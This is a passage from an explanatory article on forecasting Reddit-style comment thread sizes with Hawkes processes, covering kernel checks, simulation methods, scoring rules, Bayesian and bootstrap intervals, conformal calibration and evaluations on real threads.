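When reply links are available, the forecaster can compare the observed delays with each candidate kernel. The comparison has to allow for the end of the observation window, because slow replies to recent comments have not appeared yet. Suppose a comment is *a* hours old when the window ends, one of its replies took *d* hours, and *C*(*t*) is the fraction of direct replies that should arrive within *t* hours under the kernel. If the kernel is correct, *C*(*d*)/*C*(*a*) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If too many values are close to 1, the kernel is too fast.

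When links are unavailable, the standard check uses the area under the fitted intensity between each event and the next. If the model is right, these areas are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. In the earlier three-comment example, the three one-hour waits give areas of 0.10, 0.33 and 0.49. Three values are too few to judge the fit, but with several hundred the forecaster can plot their quantiles against the exponential distribution and see whether the model fails for short gaps or long ones.

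These checks reveal a poor fit, and comparing the kernels on held-out data shows which one predicts better, though the answer can depend on the measure used. *Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Potter, Everett and colleagues, 2025) compared a single exponential, a sum of two exponentials and a power law on 6,665 aggressive episodes recorded in 429 observation sessions.

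- In the quantile plots, the single exponential made the longest gaps too short. The other two kernels corrected this.
- For predicting the event times in sessions left out of the fit, the power law scored best, followed by the two exponentials and then the single exponential.
- For reproducing the distribution of the number of episodes per session, the single exponential was best.
- For predicting whether any episode would occur in the next 1 to 25 minutes, all three performed almost equally well.

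The single exponential kernel gave a branching number of about 0.90. The power-law kernel gave a substantial probability of a branching number above 1, which would make the expected final size infinite. The power law would therefore have been a risky choice for forecasting final sizes, even though it had the best score for event times.

In the r/ireland data, too, Meagher and Friel found that adding the daily cycle improved the fit but made no significant difference to forecasts of a thread's size 48 hours after the post. The daily cycle raised the log of the Bayes factor, a measure of the evidence for one model over another, by 331, when a value of 2.3 already counts as strong evidence. They compared only versions of the exponential kernel, so we can't tell from their result whether a lognormal or power-law kernel would have forecast better.

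A forecaster with enough finished threads can predict a thread's final size without a formula for the kernel. R depends on the kernel only through the share of replies still to come at each comment's age, and the forecaster can measure that share directly from the finished threads. If 4% of the replies in comparable finished threads came more than ten hours after the comment they answered, then a ten-hour-old comment has 4% of its direct replies still to come.

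## Do the formulas agree with simulated cascades?

The formulas agree closely with simulation. O'Brien and colleagues ran a million simulations for each check, and the average counts, prediction intervals and chance of silence all matched the calculated values. This is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but not that people reply to each other the way the model assumes.

### Simulating one comment at a time

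The most popular method is thinning, mentioned earlier. Rizoiu and colleagues set it out in steps that amount to the following:

1. Take the current intensity as an upper limit, λ*. If a comment has just arrived, include the jump it causes.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and move the clock forward by −log(u)/λ*, which is a random waiting time from a Poisson process with rate λ*.
3. Calculate the true intensity λ at the new time, and accept the proposed comment with probability λ/λ*.
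4. Return to step 1. After a rejection the clock keeps its new time, but the history gains no comment.

In the earlier three-comment example, the intensity just after the third comment, at hour 3, is 0.69. If u is 0.5, the clock moves to about hour 4. By then the intensity has fallen to 0.53, so the computer accepts the comment with probability 0.53/0.69, or 76%. If the computer left out the jump at hour 3, it would set the limit at 0.43. The true intensity stays above this limit for the next 1.8 hours, so the simulated thread would get too few comments.

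These steps work only if the intensity never rises between comments. A lognormal kernel or a daily cycle can make it rise, which requires a higher upper bound on the intensity and leads to more rejected candidate comments.

The faster method for an exponential kernel and a constant background takes the shorter of two waiting times, as mentioned earlier. The wait for a direct reply to the post is −log(u)/λ0. For the wait until a reply to any existing comment, the computer draws a second random number v and calculates

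d = 1 + β log(v)/(λ − λ0)

If d is positive, the wait is −log(d)/β. Otherwise, the existing comments never get another reply. After the third comment in the example, the chance of no further reply is 17%. This matches e^(−1.78), the probability of no reply when the three comments are expected to draw another 1.78 direct replies in total.

### Simulating one generation at a time

The other standard approach simulates the family tree generation by generation instead of in time order (*Hawkes processes in finance*, 2015). *Hawkes Processes* (2015) gives an algorithm for a constant background rate. It starts by drawing the number of immigrants from a Poisson distribution and giving each a random time within the window. In a thread, the immigrants are the direct replies to the post.

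Each of these comments gets a Poisson number of replies with mean ξ, and each reply gets a random delay from the kernel. The delay is −log(u)/β for the exponential kernel and c(u^(−1/β) − 1) for the shifted power law. With β = 0.3 and c = 36 seconds, the power law gives a delay of 5.4 minutes for u = 0.5 and nine days for u = 0.05. The simulation discards replies that fall after the end of the window, since their descendants would be even later. It repeats these steps for each new generation until a generation has no comments, then sorts all the comments by time.

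*Sparklen* (2025), which presents a software package for Hawkes processes, notes that this method produces the exact number of events without rejecting any proposals. It also doesn't add up the effects of all earlier comments, so it is usually the better choice for a power-law kernel.

A cruder approach advances time in fixed steps and allows at most one comment per step, which works badly for fast kernels. With β = 1 and c = 0.01, half of all replies arrive within 0.01 units of time, so even a step of that length would miss many of them. O'Brien and colleagues mention the limitations of discrete-time simulation when they report their power-law results, but the results still agreed well with the theory.

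### Continuing a thread from its history

A simulated forecast has to start from the comments already observed. With thinning, this only requires entering their times in the history and starting the clock at T.

In the generation method, a comment of age a draws a Poisson number of further replies with mean ξ(1 − C(a)), and their delays are drawn from the part of the kernel beyond a. In the evenly spaced history with ξ = 0.8, the comment at hour 9 is expected to draw 0.57 more replies and the comment at hour 1 only 0.04. All nine comments together are expected to draw 1.92, whereas a program that treated them as new at hour 10 would give them 7.2 on average.

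To allow for superspreading, Meagher and Friel add a step before each run that draws a random attractiveness for every existing comment, based on the replies it has received and the time it has had to receive them.

### The checks by O'Brien and colleagues

The simulations covered new cascades and forecasts of partly observed ones. All the forecasts ran from T = 10 to time 20.

| Starting point | Background rate | Kernel | ξ |
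|---|---|---|---|
| New cascade | 0.1 | Exponential, mean delay 1/3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| New cascade | 0.1 | Power law, β = 0.3, c = 0.01 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| New cascade, purely self-exciting | 0.8φ(t) | Exponential, mean delay 1/3 | 0.8 |
| One simulated history | 1.5 | Exponential, mean delay 3 | 0.8 |
| One simulated history | 1 | Power law, β = 1, c = 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two invented ten-event histories | 0.1 | Exponential, mean delay 3 | 0.8 |
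| Evenly spaced history | 0.1 | Exponential, mean delay 3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |

For new cascades with the exponential kernel, the formula gives average sizes at time 10 of 2.2, 2.9 and 5.3 for the three branching numbers. The simulated averages followed the calculated curves, and the simulated size distributions matched the calculated ones at three different times. The power-law kernel has no simple formula for the average, so O'Brien and colleagues calculated it from the inverted generating function, and the result also matched the simulations.

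In the purely self-exciting case, the post attracts replies by the same rule as a comment. The expected size is 3.8 at time 2 and 4.8 at time 5, and approaches 5. The 95% interval is very wide in both theory and simulations. For finished cascades, the Borel distribution has a mean of 5 and gives an interval from 1 to 31.

To test forecasts from simulated histories, O'Brien and colleagues generated one cascade up to T = 10 and then a million continuations of it. They call the agreement between the formulas and the simulations "exceptionally good" for both kernels. The exponential case is the better test of whether the formulas use the history correctly, because in a typical history with those parameters, existing comments account for about 21 of the 53 further events expected by time 20. Under the power law with β = 1, they usually account for only about 0.1 of 20, because a comment one unit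 of time old has already drawn 99% of its replies. A power law with β = 0.3 would have been a harder test.

The two ten-event histories test the effect of comment ages directly. The simulated averages matched the expected totals of 16.8 for the evenly spaced history and 20.4 for the late burst. The upper limits of the prediction intervals also matched and were higher for the late burst.

The last check was the chance that the evenly spaced thread gets no further comments. The correct formula gives these values:

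| Window after T = 10 | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of time | 79% | 64% | 52% |
| 10 units of time | 23% | 12% | 5.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues report excellent agreement here as well. The printed formula has the wrong sign, so their plotted curves must have come from the correct one.

All this agreement appears in plots, without a table of differences. A million runs are enough for a much stricter comparison. For the evenly spaced history, the standard error of the simulated average is about 0.006 comments, far too small to see on a graph. The extreme tail is less certain, because a size with probability 1 in 100,000 would occur only about ten times.

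### What the agreement proves

The simulations and the formulas use the same model and the same known parameters, so any disagreement between them would mean a mistake in the algebra, the numerical inversion or the simulation program. If they agree, all three are probably correct for the cases tested. Agreement does not show that real commenters behave like a Hawkes process, because the comparison uses no real data.

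The checks also included no forecasts with a background rate that declines over time. The printed formulas for that case contain the two errors described earlier, a missing ξ and a wrong exponent. A few simulated continuations with a declining background would have exposed both.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions can only be as good as the parameters estimated from data. Their simulations do not test how estimation errors affect the predictions, because the forecaster always knows the true parameter values.

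### Judging forecasts by their coverage

A real thread has only one outcome, so a forecaster can't compare its predictive distribution with a million alternative outcomes. A forecast that gave a 3% chance to the actual number of comments may still have been perfect, so the forecaster has to examine many threads together.

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. With 100 independent threads, correct 95% intervals will usually contain between 91 and 99 of the outcomes, so a small test can detect only large errors. Because thread sizes are whole numbers, few intervals contain exactly 95% of the probability. The interval for the evenly spaced thread's final size, for example, contains 97.6%. The observed coverage should therefore match the average probability inside the intervals.

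Good coverage alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster could get 95% coverage by predicting between zero and a million comments for 19 threads out of 20 and an impossible range for the other. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend making predictive distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them consistent with the outcomes.

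The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution instead of a single interval. For a continuous quantity, it is the predicted probability of a value no higher than the outcome. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Counts need an adjustment because their cumulative probabilities rise in jumps. Let F(k) be the predicted probability of at most k further comments. If y comments arrive, the forecaster draws a random value between F(y − 1) and F(y). For the evenly spaced thread's final size, two further comments would give a value between 0.27 and 0.37, and zero would give a value between 0 and 0.15. Without this step, no value could fall below 0.15. A non-random alternative spreads each outcome's weight evenly over its range. *pit {surveillance}*, by Paul and Meyer, documents an R function for this method, based on work by Czado,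 Gneiting and Held.

Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, explain how to read a histogram of these values:

- A U shape means the predictive distributions are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means they are too wide.
- A slope usually means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

They advise against formally testing for flatness in most applications because forecasts are often correlated. For example, threads that react to the same news story may all grow larger than predicted.

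A flat histogram does not prove that forecasts are good. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with three inferior ones, and all four histograms were essentially flat. One of the inferior forecasters ignored current conditions and issued the same distribution every time. A website that forecast the forum's historical distribution of sizes for every new thread would also get a flat histogram, but its forecasts would not help identify which threads will grow.

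### The log score and CRPS

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the predictive distribution and the outcome. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) defines a proper scoring rule as one whose expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. Forecasters then have no reason to overstate or understate their confidence.

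The log score is a penalty equal to −log p(y), where p(y) is the predicted probability of the actual count. For the final size of the evenly spaced thread, the penalty is 1.9 if no more comments arrive and 2.7 if four more do. It would be 8.8 for exactly 100 more comments, which have a predicted probability of 0.014%.

A forecast based on simulation can give such rare outcomes an estimated probability of zero. Among 1,000 simulated continuations, there is an 86% chance that none has exactly 100 further comments. If the thread then received exactly 100, the log score's penalty would be infinite. The log score is much easier to use with the generating function, which gives every possible count a positive probability.

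CRPS takes the distance between the forecast and the outcome into account. For counts, it is

CRPS = Σ F(k)² for k below y + Σ (1 − F(k))² for k from y upward

Suppose two forecasters predict the number of further comments in a thread, and two comments arrive:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 1.61 | 0.33 |

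Forecaster A's cumulative probabilities are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the CRPS is 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.66. Both forecasters gave the true outcome a probability of 20%, so they have the same log score. Forecaster B has the lower CRPS because B put more of the remaining probability close to two.

An equivalent formula is E|Y − y| − ½E|Y − Y′|, where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. For Forecaster A, this gives 1.20 − 0.54 = 0.66. Brehmer and colleagues state this version correctly, but their formula with two sums puts k = y in the first sum instead of the second. As written, that formula gives a perfect forecast a penalty of 1 instead of 0.

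The second version suits simulated continuations because it needs only the average distance from the runs to the outcome and between pairs of runs. Meagher and Friel use it with 100 simulated sizes per thread. They calculate a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average CRPS to that of a baseline. Their baseline is the distribution of thread sizes in the training data. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that only matches the baseline scores 0.

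CRPS is measured in comments, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Bosse and colleagues warn that average scores therefore tend to depend mostly on the largest quantities. On a forum where most threads are tiny, a few enormous ones could determine which model scores best. The log score is less sensitive to size but penalizes overconfidence much more severely, so it makes sense to report both.

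The score for a single-number forecast should match the number reported. The final-size forecast for the evenly spaced thread has a mean of 9.6 and a median of 4. Reporting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, while reporting the mean minimizes the expected squared error. A forecast mean x can also be scored against the observed count y with x − y log x, which Brehmer and colleagues call the Poisson score. It does not require the counts to follow a Poisson distribution.

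### A stricter simulation test

Simulation can also test the whole forecasting method if the forecaster has to estimate the parameters. The procedure is:

1. Choose the true parameters and simulate a thread up to time T + r.
2. Hide everything after T and fit the model to the rest, without using the true parameters.
3. Calculate the 95% prediction interval from the fitted model.
4. Check whether the hidden count falls inside it.
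5. Repeat this for thousands of threads and calculate the coverage.

The forecaster should also calculate an interval for each thread from the true parameters. These intervals should reach the intended coverage. If they do and the intervals from fitted parameters fall short, the difference comes from estimating the parameters.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) uses a more efficient version of step 4 for clinical trials. It calculates the probability that the interval contains the future count under the true parameters, rather than checking one outcome, and averages this probability over the simulated datasets. The same method works for threads. For example, if a fitted model gives the evenly spaced thread an interval of 0 to 19 further comments, and the true values are R = 1.92 and ξ = 0.8, the number of further comments has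 about an 86% chance of falling in that interval. The run then contributes 0.86 to the average instead of 0 or 1. In the trial simulations, intervals that treated the fitted parameters as exact consistently had lower coverage than intervals that allowed for estimation error.

*Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes* (2021) simulates Hawkes processes to find how often confidence intervals for the parameters contain the true values, and reports that coverage for the branching number gets worse as the branching number rises. These results apply to parameter estimates, so prediction intervals need to be tested separately.

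The simulated threads should resemble the ones the website will forecast. If it forecasts only threads with at least ten comments, the test should include only those threads too. Fits that fail or give a branching number above 1 have to stay in the results, because leaving out the hardest cases would make the method look better than it is. The forecaster can then repeat the test with threads simulated from a lognormal kernel but fitted with an exponential one, to see how much the wrong kernel reduces coverage.

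## What do the intervals leave out, and how can they be corrected?

The intervals described so far treat the branching number, the kernel and the background rate as exact, but a forecaster has to estimate them. Intervals that ignore the estimation error are called plug-in intervals, and they are usually too narrow. They are also inaccurate wherever real threads depart from the model.

### The cost of treating estimates as exact

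Take the evenly spaced history again, with comments at hours 1 to 9, a forecast at hour 10 and no more direct replies to the post. Three plausible branching numbers give very different forecasts of the final size:

| ξ | Expected further comments | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 0 to 28 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 15.5 | 0 to 53 |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 46.5 | 0 to about 145 |

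Ten events are too few to distinguish these values. If five of the nine comments are replies to other comments, the log-likelihoods of the three values differ by less than 0.08, and the standard error of the estimate is about a third.

A forecaster who estimates 0.7 when the true value is 0.9 will report an upper limit of 28, which the thread has a 19% chance of exceeding. With an estimate of 0.8, the chance is 10%. Overestimates in other threads do not make up for this, because an interval that should contain about 97.5% of the probability can gain at most 2.5 points by being too wide but can lose far more by being too narrow.

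*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) distinguishes conditional coverage, which is the coverage for one particular set of data, from unconditional coverage, which is the average over all the data that could have arisen. The forecaster who estimates 0.7 has a conditional coverage of 81%. Unconditional coverage is better for comparing methods because it does not depend on what happened by chance in one thread.

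A search for studies that measured the coverage of comment-thread forecasts with estimated parameters found none. O'Brien and colleagues checked their intervals only with the true parameters. The closest evidence comes from other subjects:

- In short simulated records in *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes*, standard 95% confidence intervals for the parameters mostly contained the true value only 82% to 89% of the time.
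- *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) forecasts violent incidents on hospital wards over five weeks that the fit had not used. The actual total fell within the 95% range on every ward. But each ward supplied only one outcome, which is too little to measure coverage accurately.

The kernel's decay rate is uncertain too. Santos (2021), in *Surfacing Estimation Uncertainty in the Decay Parameters of Hawkes Processes*, warns that estimates of this rate for exponential kernels vary widely when there are few events or when the process changes suddenly, and that users often do not quantify this uncertainty.

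### Uneven reply counts

Uneven reply counts also make the interval too narrow, and a formula shows by how much. Suppose a comment draws a random number of direct replies with mean ξ and variance σ². Its subtree consists of the comment itself and one smaller subtree for each reply. The variance V of the subtree's size then has two sources, the unpredictable sizes of the smaller subtrees and the unpredictable number of them:

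V = ξV + σ²/(1 − ξ)²

Solving for V gives

V = σ²/(1 − ξ)³

For Poisson counts σ² equals ξ, which gives the earlier formula.

If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with ξ = 0.8 and ψ = 1 instead of a Poisson distribution, the chance of no reply rises from 45% to 56%, and σ² rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.8² = 1.44. Dividing σ² by (1 − 0.8)³ = 0.008 gives the subtree variance of 180 mentioned earlier, compared with 100 for Poisson counts.

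If the number of remaining direct replies in the evenly spaced thread is still Poisson with mean 1.92, each of them adds 180 + 5² = 205 to the variance of the final size, where a Poisson model would add 125. The standard deviation rises from 15.5 to 19.8, and the upper limit of the interval from 53 to about 62. Raising ξ from 0.8 to 0.9 has a much larger effect. Comments on a real forum may also be less uneven than in this example. Meagher and Friel estimate ψ at about 7 for comments on r/ireland, which would raise the subtree variance only from 100 to 111.

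The number of replies still to come also depends on how many a comment has already drawn, as mentioned earlier. In Meagher and Friel's model, if the time of day has no effect, a comment of age a with z replies has a reply rate that follows a gamma distribution with shape ψ + z and rate parameter ψ/ξ + C(a). The expected number of replies still to come is therefore

(1 − C(a)) (ψ + z) / (ψ/ξ + C(a))

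### Daily rhythms, drift and shocks

A forecast that ignores the daily rhythm of reader activity will be too high at some hours and too low at others. Suppose readers are 0.4 times as active as average for eight hours at night and 1.3 times as active for the other sixteen. With ξ = 0.8 and a mean delay of three hours, a comment made at the start of the night draws 0.37 direct replies on average, and one made at the start of the day draws 1.04. A model that ignores the rhythm predicts 0.8 for both. Its intervals could have the right coverage over a whole day and still be wrong at most hours, so a forecaster should check coverage separately by time of day.

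The branching number can also fall as readers lose interest. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.7 at hour 10, the evenly spaced thread should gain 5.6 comments instead of 9.6, but a forecaster can't detect the change from the first ten hours of comments. *Hierarchical Probabilistic Conformal Prediction for Distributed Energy Resources Adoption* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) handles a similar problem in a Hawkes model of rooftop solar installations in Indianapolis. It multiplies the whole intensity by a factor that changes over time, because sales slow as fewer households remain without panels. A forecaster could estimate such a factor for comments from finished threads.

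Outside shocks are harder to include. Suppose a link from a popular site sends one thread in 20 far above its interval. Coverage that would otherwise be 97.6% falls to 92.7%, however well the forecaster has estimated ξ. The model can include the source of the shocks if it is measurable. In the plant-disease study discussed next, the background rate depends on the weather, so a forecaster has to forecast the weather too.

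### Simulating from the posterior distribution

The Bayesian correction replaces the single estimate with a posterior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of parameters after seeing the data. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Choose a prior distribution and combine it with the likelihood to get the posterior.
2. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior.
3. Use those parameters to simulate the thread forward from its observed history, and record the number of further comments.
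4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded numbers.

*Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (Ross and Markwick, 2026) gives a simple update for the branching number when each event's parent and the kernel are known. A gamma prior with shape p and rate parameter q becomes a gamma posterior with shape p + m and rate parameter q + ΣC, where m is the number of triggered events and ΣC is the exposure. The paper truncates the distribution at 1 to keep the process subcritical. If the parents are unknown, the sampler alternates between drawing a parent for each event and drawing new parameters.

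For the thread with nine comments, take m = 5, an exposure of 6.6 and a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The posterior density is then proportional to ξ⁵e^(−6.6ξ). Because the final size has an exact formula for each ξ, the forecaster can average that formula over the posterior without simulating anything:

| Method | 95% interval for further comments |
|---|---|
| Plug-in, ξ̂ = 0.76 | 0 to 39 |
| Average over the posterior | 0 to about 80 |

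Under the posterior, the chance of more than 39 further comments is about 5%, twice what the plug-in interval allows. The extra probability lies far above 39, so the upper limit has to double to bring the chance of exceeding it back to about 2.5%.

The mean of this forecast is infinite because the posterior gives some probability to values of ξ arbitrarily close to 1, where the average subtree size, 1/(1 − ξ), grows without limit. The forecaster should report the median and the interval, or forecast over a limited window, for which the mean is finite.

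With so few events, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. Without the cut-off, a flat prior would give a 35% posterior probability that ξ is above 1, and Meagher and Friel's gamma prior would give about 5%. This is another reason to learn the prior from finished threads.

*Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) applies the method to apple scab, a fungal disease. Spore traps in a Polish orchard recorded 215 releases in the spring of 2011. Even 215 events left considerable uncertainty about the branching number. Its posterior mean was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.74, which implies an average branch size between 1.9 and 3.8 events.

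The researchers fitted the model to the first two thirds of the season, drew 500 sets of parameters and simulated the last third with each. They also forecast three 48-hour periods in 2012, with low, medium and high activity. The 95% bands contained the observed counts in all four tests, although the median was slightly too low at the end of the 2011 season. The forecasts used the observed weather, so real forecasts would need wider bands. Four successes are weak evidence, since intervals with 80% coverage would contain the observed counts in all four of four independent tests 41% of the time.

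Ross and Markwick go further and estimate the shape of the kernel too. They represent it as a mixture of lognormal curves and fit the mixture along with the other parameters, so the forecast includes uncertainty about the kernel's shape. In simulations, this flexibility clearly improved the predictive score when the true kernel mixed fast and slow responses, and made little difference when it was exponential.

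They tested the model on large stock-market losses, high values of a volatility index, strong wind gusts and deaths from terrorism. The flexible kernel predicted held-out events better than the exponential kernel in all four data sets. Their 90% intervals for the largest held-out excess over a threshold contained the actual value every time, but some were very wide. For terrorism, the interval ran from 194 to 2,464 deaths above the threshold, and the actual figure was 484. These intervals are for the size of the largest event, so they do not test forecasts of the number of events.

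Posterior simulation accounts for uncertainty about the parameters of the chosen model. It still gives the wrong interval if the model assumes Poisson reply counts when real counts vary more than that, or if the model leaves out the forum's daily rhythm.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the error in the parameters by repeating the estimation on artificial data:

1. Fit the model to the observed thread.
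2. Simulate a new thread from the fitted model over the same observation window.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated thread.
4. Use the new estimates to simulate a continuation of the real thread, and record the number of further comments.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take the percentiles.

The method requires no prior, but it assumes that the new estimates scatter around the fitted values roughly as the fitted values scatter around the true values, which is doubtful for a thread with ten events.

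The example shows how badly it can fail. If we keep the nine comment times fixed and redraw the number of replies to comments from a Poisson distribution with mean 5, the new estimate of ξ is that number divided by 6.6, which is above 1 in 24% of draws. In about 12% of the simulated futures, the thread never ends. Since a 95% interval leaves only 2.5% of futures above its upper limit, the upper limit for the final size is infinite.

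A more useful approach for a forum is to draw whole finished threads at random, with replacement, and fit the model to each new collection. Because the variation comes from real threads, the spread of the estimates also reflects uneven replies. Simulating the rest of a thread still requires a model that allows for uneven replies. Pooling threads also narrows the estimates. Using 2,017 training threads, Meagher and Friel estimated the branching number for comments to be between 0.62 and 0.68.

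In shorter records, the accuracy of the confidence intervals depends on how the resampling is done. *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes* compares bootstraps that keep the fitted intensity fixed with ones that recalculate it from each set of simulated events. With the intensity fixed, the intervals' coverage was close to 95%, though it was slightly low for the branching number in one model. Recalculating it led to errors similar to those of standard confidence intervals.

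The simulated clinical trials mentioned earlier provide better evidence on forecasts. In one set of simulations in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials*, the bootstrap intervals had at least the intended coverage in every scenario, though coverage was slightly lower for forecasts further ahead. One patient's event does not trigger events in other patients in these trials, so a self-exciting process could be harder to forecast.

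### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration corrects the interval by measuring how far past forecasts missed. For a forum with many finished threads, a standard version works as follows:

1. Fit the model to one group of finished threads.
2. Take n other finished threads, hide everything after hour 10, and calculate an interval from L to U for each.
3. Compare each interval with the actual count y. The error is L − y or y − U, whichever is larger. It is positive if the count fell outside the interval and negative if it fell strictly inside.
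4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
5. Subtract this error from the lower limit of the new thread's interval and add it to the upper limit.

With 99 past threads, step 4 selects the 95th smallest error. If the new thread resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that its error is no larger than the selected one, and so that the corrected interval contains the count. If the selected error is 12, the interval from 0 to 39 becomes 0 to 51.

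The argument holds even if the Hawkes model is wrong, because the past errors include the effects of poor parameter estimates, uneven replies and the wrong kernel. But a poor model needs wider intervals to reach the same coverage.

The guarantee applies to the average over all threads. If one thread in 20 is large and every interval for a large thread misses, overall coverage can still be 95%. Adding the same 12 comments to every interval makes little sense on a forum where most threads are tiny. The forecaster can divide each error by the standard deviation of its forecast before sorting, then multiply the selected value by the standard deviation for the new thread. Calibrating large and small forecasts separately also helps, if each group has enough threads.

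Zhou and Zhu use a different measure of error in their solar forecasts. They simulate several possible counts for each past month and measure the distance from the actual count to the nearest simulated one. The new interval runs from the lowest simulated count minus the selected error to the highest plus that error. To keep the intervals valid when added together, they use the largest error among all circuits connected to the same substation.

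The data contain 1,742 installations on 245 circuits and 51 substations from 2010 to 2024. Coverage was close to the 90% target for both circuits and substations, while competing methods gave intervals that either covered too little or were too wide. The substation result is a better test than the circuit result, because an average circuit gained only about one installation every two years, so a forecast of zero would have been right in most months.

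*Impact of power outages on the adoption of residential solar photovoltaic* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calibration with a Hawkes model of power outages, and feeds the outage forecasts into a separate model of solar adoption. The paper projects outages to 2040 using records from 2014 to 2023, and reports the size of the forecast errors but not the coverage of the intervals. Past errors are a much weaker guide that far ahead, particularly if the climate and the grid change.

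### Calibrating on many threads or within one

The ranking argument requires the threads to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This is a reasonable approximation for threads from the same forum, observed for the same length of time. It fails if the forum changes its ranking system after the calibration threads end, or if the forecaster calibrates on all threads but forecasts only those that already have ten comments. Threads about the same news story also add less information to the calibration set than the same number of unrelated threads would.

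Calibrating within one thread means forecasting each hour from the hours before it and collecting the errors. These errors are not exchangeable, because the hours have an order and each affects the next. A thread also slows down as it ages, so errors from its busy first hours are poor estimates of the errors in its last hours. Ten hours would give at most ten errors, but a 95% interval needs at least 19.

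The solar study calibrates on successive months of one long record, so Zhou and Zhu assume instead that the errors have a stable distribution over time and that the dependence between them fades as the months get further apart. Under these assumptions, coverage approaches the target as the number of months grows. They also give more weight to recent months, in case conditions are changing. In their simulations, correlation between successive periods had little effect on coverage.

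Their guarantee for a limited number of months is much weaker. It depends on a sum W that measures how strongly the errors depend on one another. With W = 0.1 and a 90% target, their formula needs about 42,000 periods to give a usable setting, but fifteen years contain only 180 months, so in practice the method relies on the long-run result and the tests. A forum that gets hundreds of posts a day can collect enough separate threads for the ranking argument within a week, though it will need new ones whenever its readers' habits change.

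## How well do the forecasts do on real comment threads?

Hawkes forecasts of real threads are useful once a few hours of comments have arrived, but there is little evidence that they help before the first comment. Three studies have tested them on Reddit. In the two older ones, the choice of threads or the error measure makes the results hard to apply, so the best evidence comes from Meagher and Friel's test on r/ireland.

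### Large threads on Reddit

Medvedev and colleagues ran the first large test. They drew two samples from each of four years (2008, 2010, 2012 and 2014), one of 8,000 threads with 50 to 200 points and a similar one with 200 to 2,000 points. They fitted the model to the first 4, 6, 8 or 12 hours of each thread, simulated the rest 50 times and used the average size as the forecast.

They compared the Hawkes model with two others. The dynamic Poisson model gives the thread a rate that rises and falls along a fixed lognormal curve, so comments have no effect on later ones. The reinforced Poisson process multiplies a similar curve by a factor that grows with the number of comments so far:

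e^(−d) + e^(−2d) + … + e^(−kd)

Here k is the number of comments and d is a positive constant. With d = 0.1, the first comment adds 0.90 to the factor and the twentieth adds 0.14. The factor doesn't depend on the age of a comment, so a burst in the last ten minutes has the same effect as the same burst three hours ago.

The first test measured the probability each model assigned to the times of the later comments. With four hours of data, all three models scored about the same. The Hawkes model scored clearly better than the others after eight hours on threads of up to 200 points, when about 30% of the activity was still to come. On larger threads, it did so after six hours.

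The Hawkes model did not have the same advantage in forecasting size. Its errors were larger than those of the other two models after a short observation period and similar after a long one. Medvedev and colleagues blame the number of parameters, because they fitted all six to each thread separately. Their estimate of the branching number is also too low early in a thread, for the reason given earlier. They suggest fixing some parameters in advance, which a forecaster could do by pooling data from other threads.

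The size results cover only threads of up to 200 points. The printed formula for the error is the forecast minus the true size, divided by the true size, with no absolute value. If the calculation followed this formula, forecasts that were too high and too low could offset each other in the median. The study also doesn't compare its forecasts with the simplest one, which uses the current count as the final size. After 12 hours, more than 80% of the activity is over on average, so that forecast would typically miss by less than 20%.

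A bigger problem is that the researchers selected threads by their final size, which a forecaster would not know. Suppose that 100 threads each have ten comments after four hours, and that 90 stop at 15 comments while the other ten reach 60. A test limited to threads with at least 50 comments would include only those ten, so a model that always predicted 60 would get a perfect score. Across all 100 threads, its forecast would be four times the actual size for 90 of them.

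The study also did not test prediction intervals. The 50 simulated sizes for each thread would have given a rough interval, but the researchers used only their average.

They did check whether simulated threads had the right shape. They fitted the model to finished threads and counted the comments at each depth of the tree. The Hawkes model came closer to the real counts, especially for large threads, than a model in which new comments tend to attach to the post or to comments that already have many replies. This is evidence for the family-tree description, but it is not a forecast, because the fit used the whole thread.

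### Forecasting from the post alone

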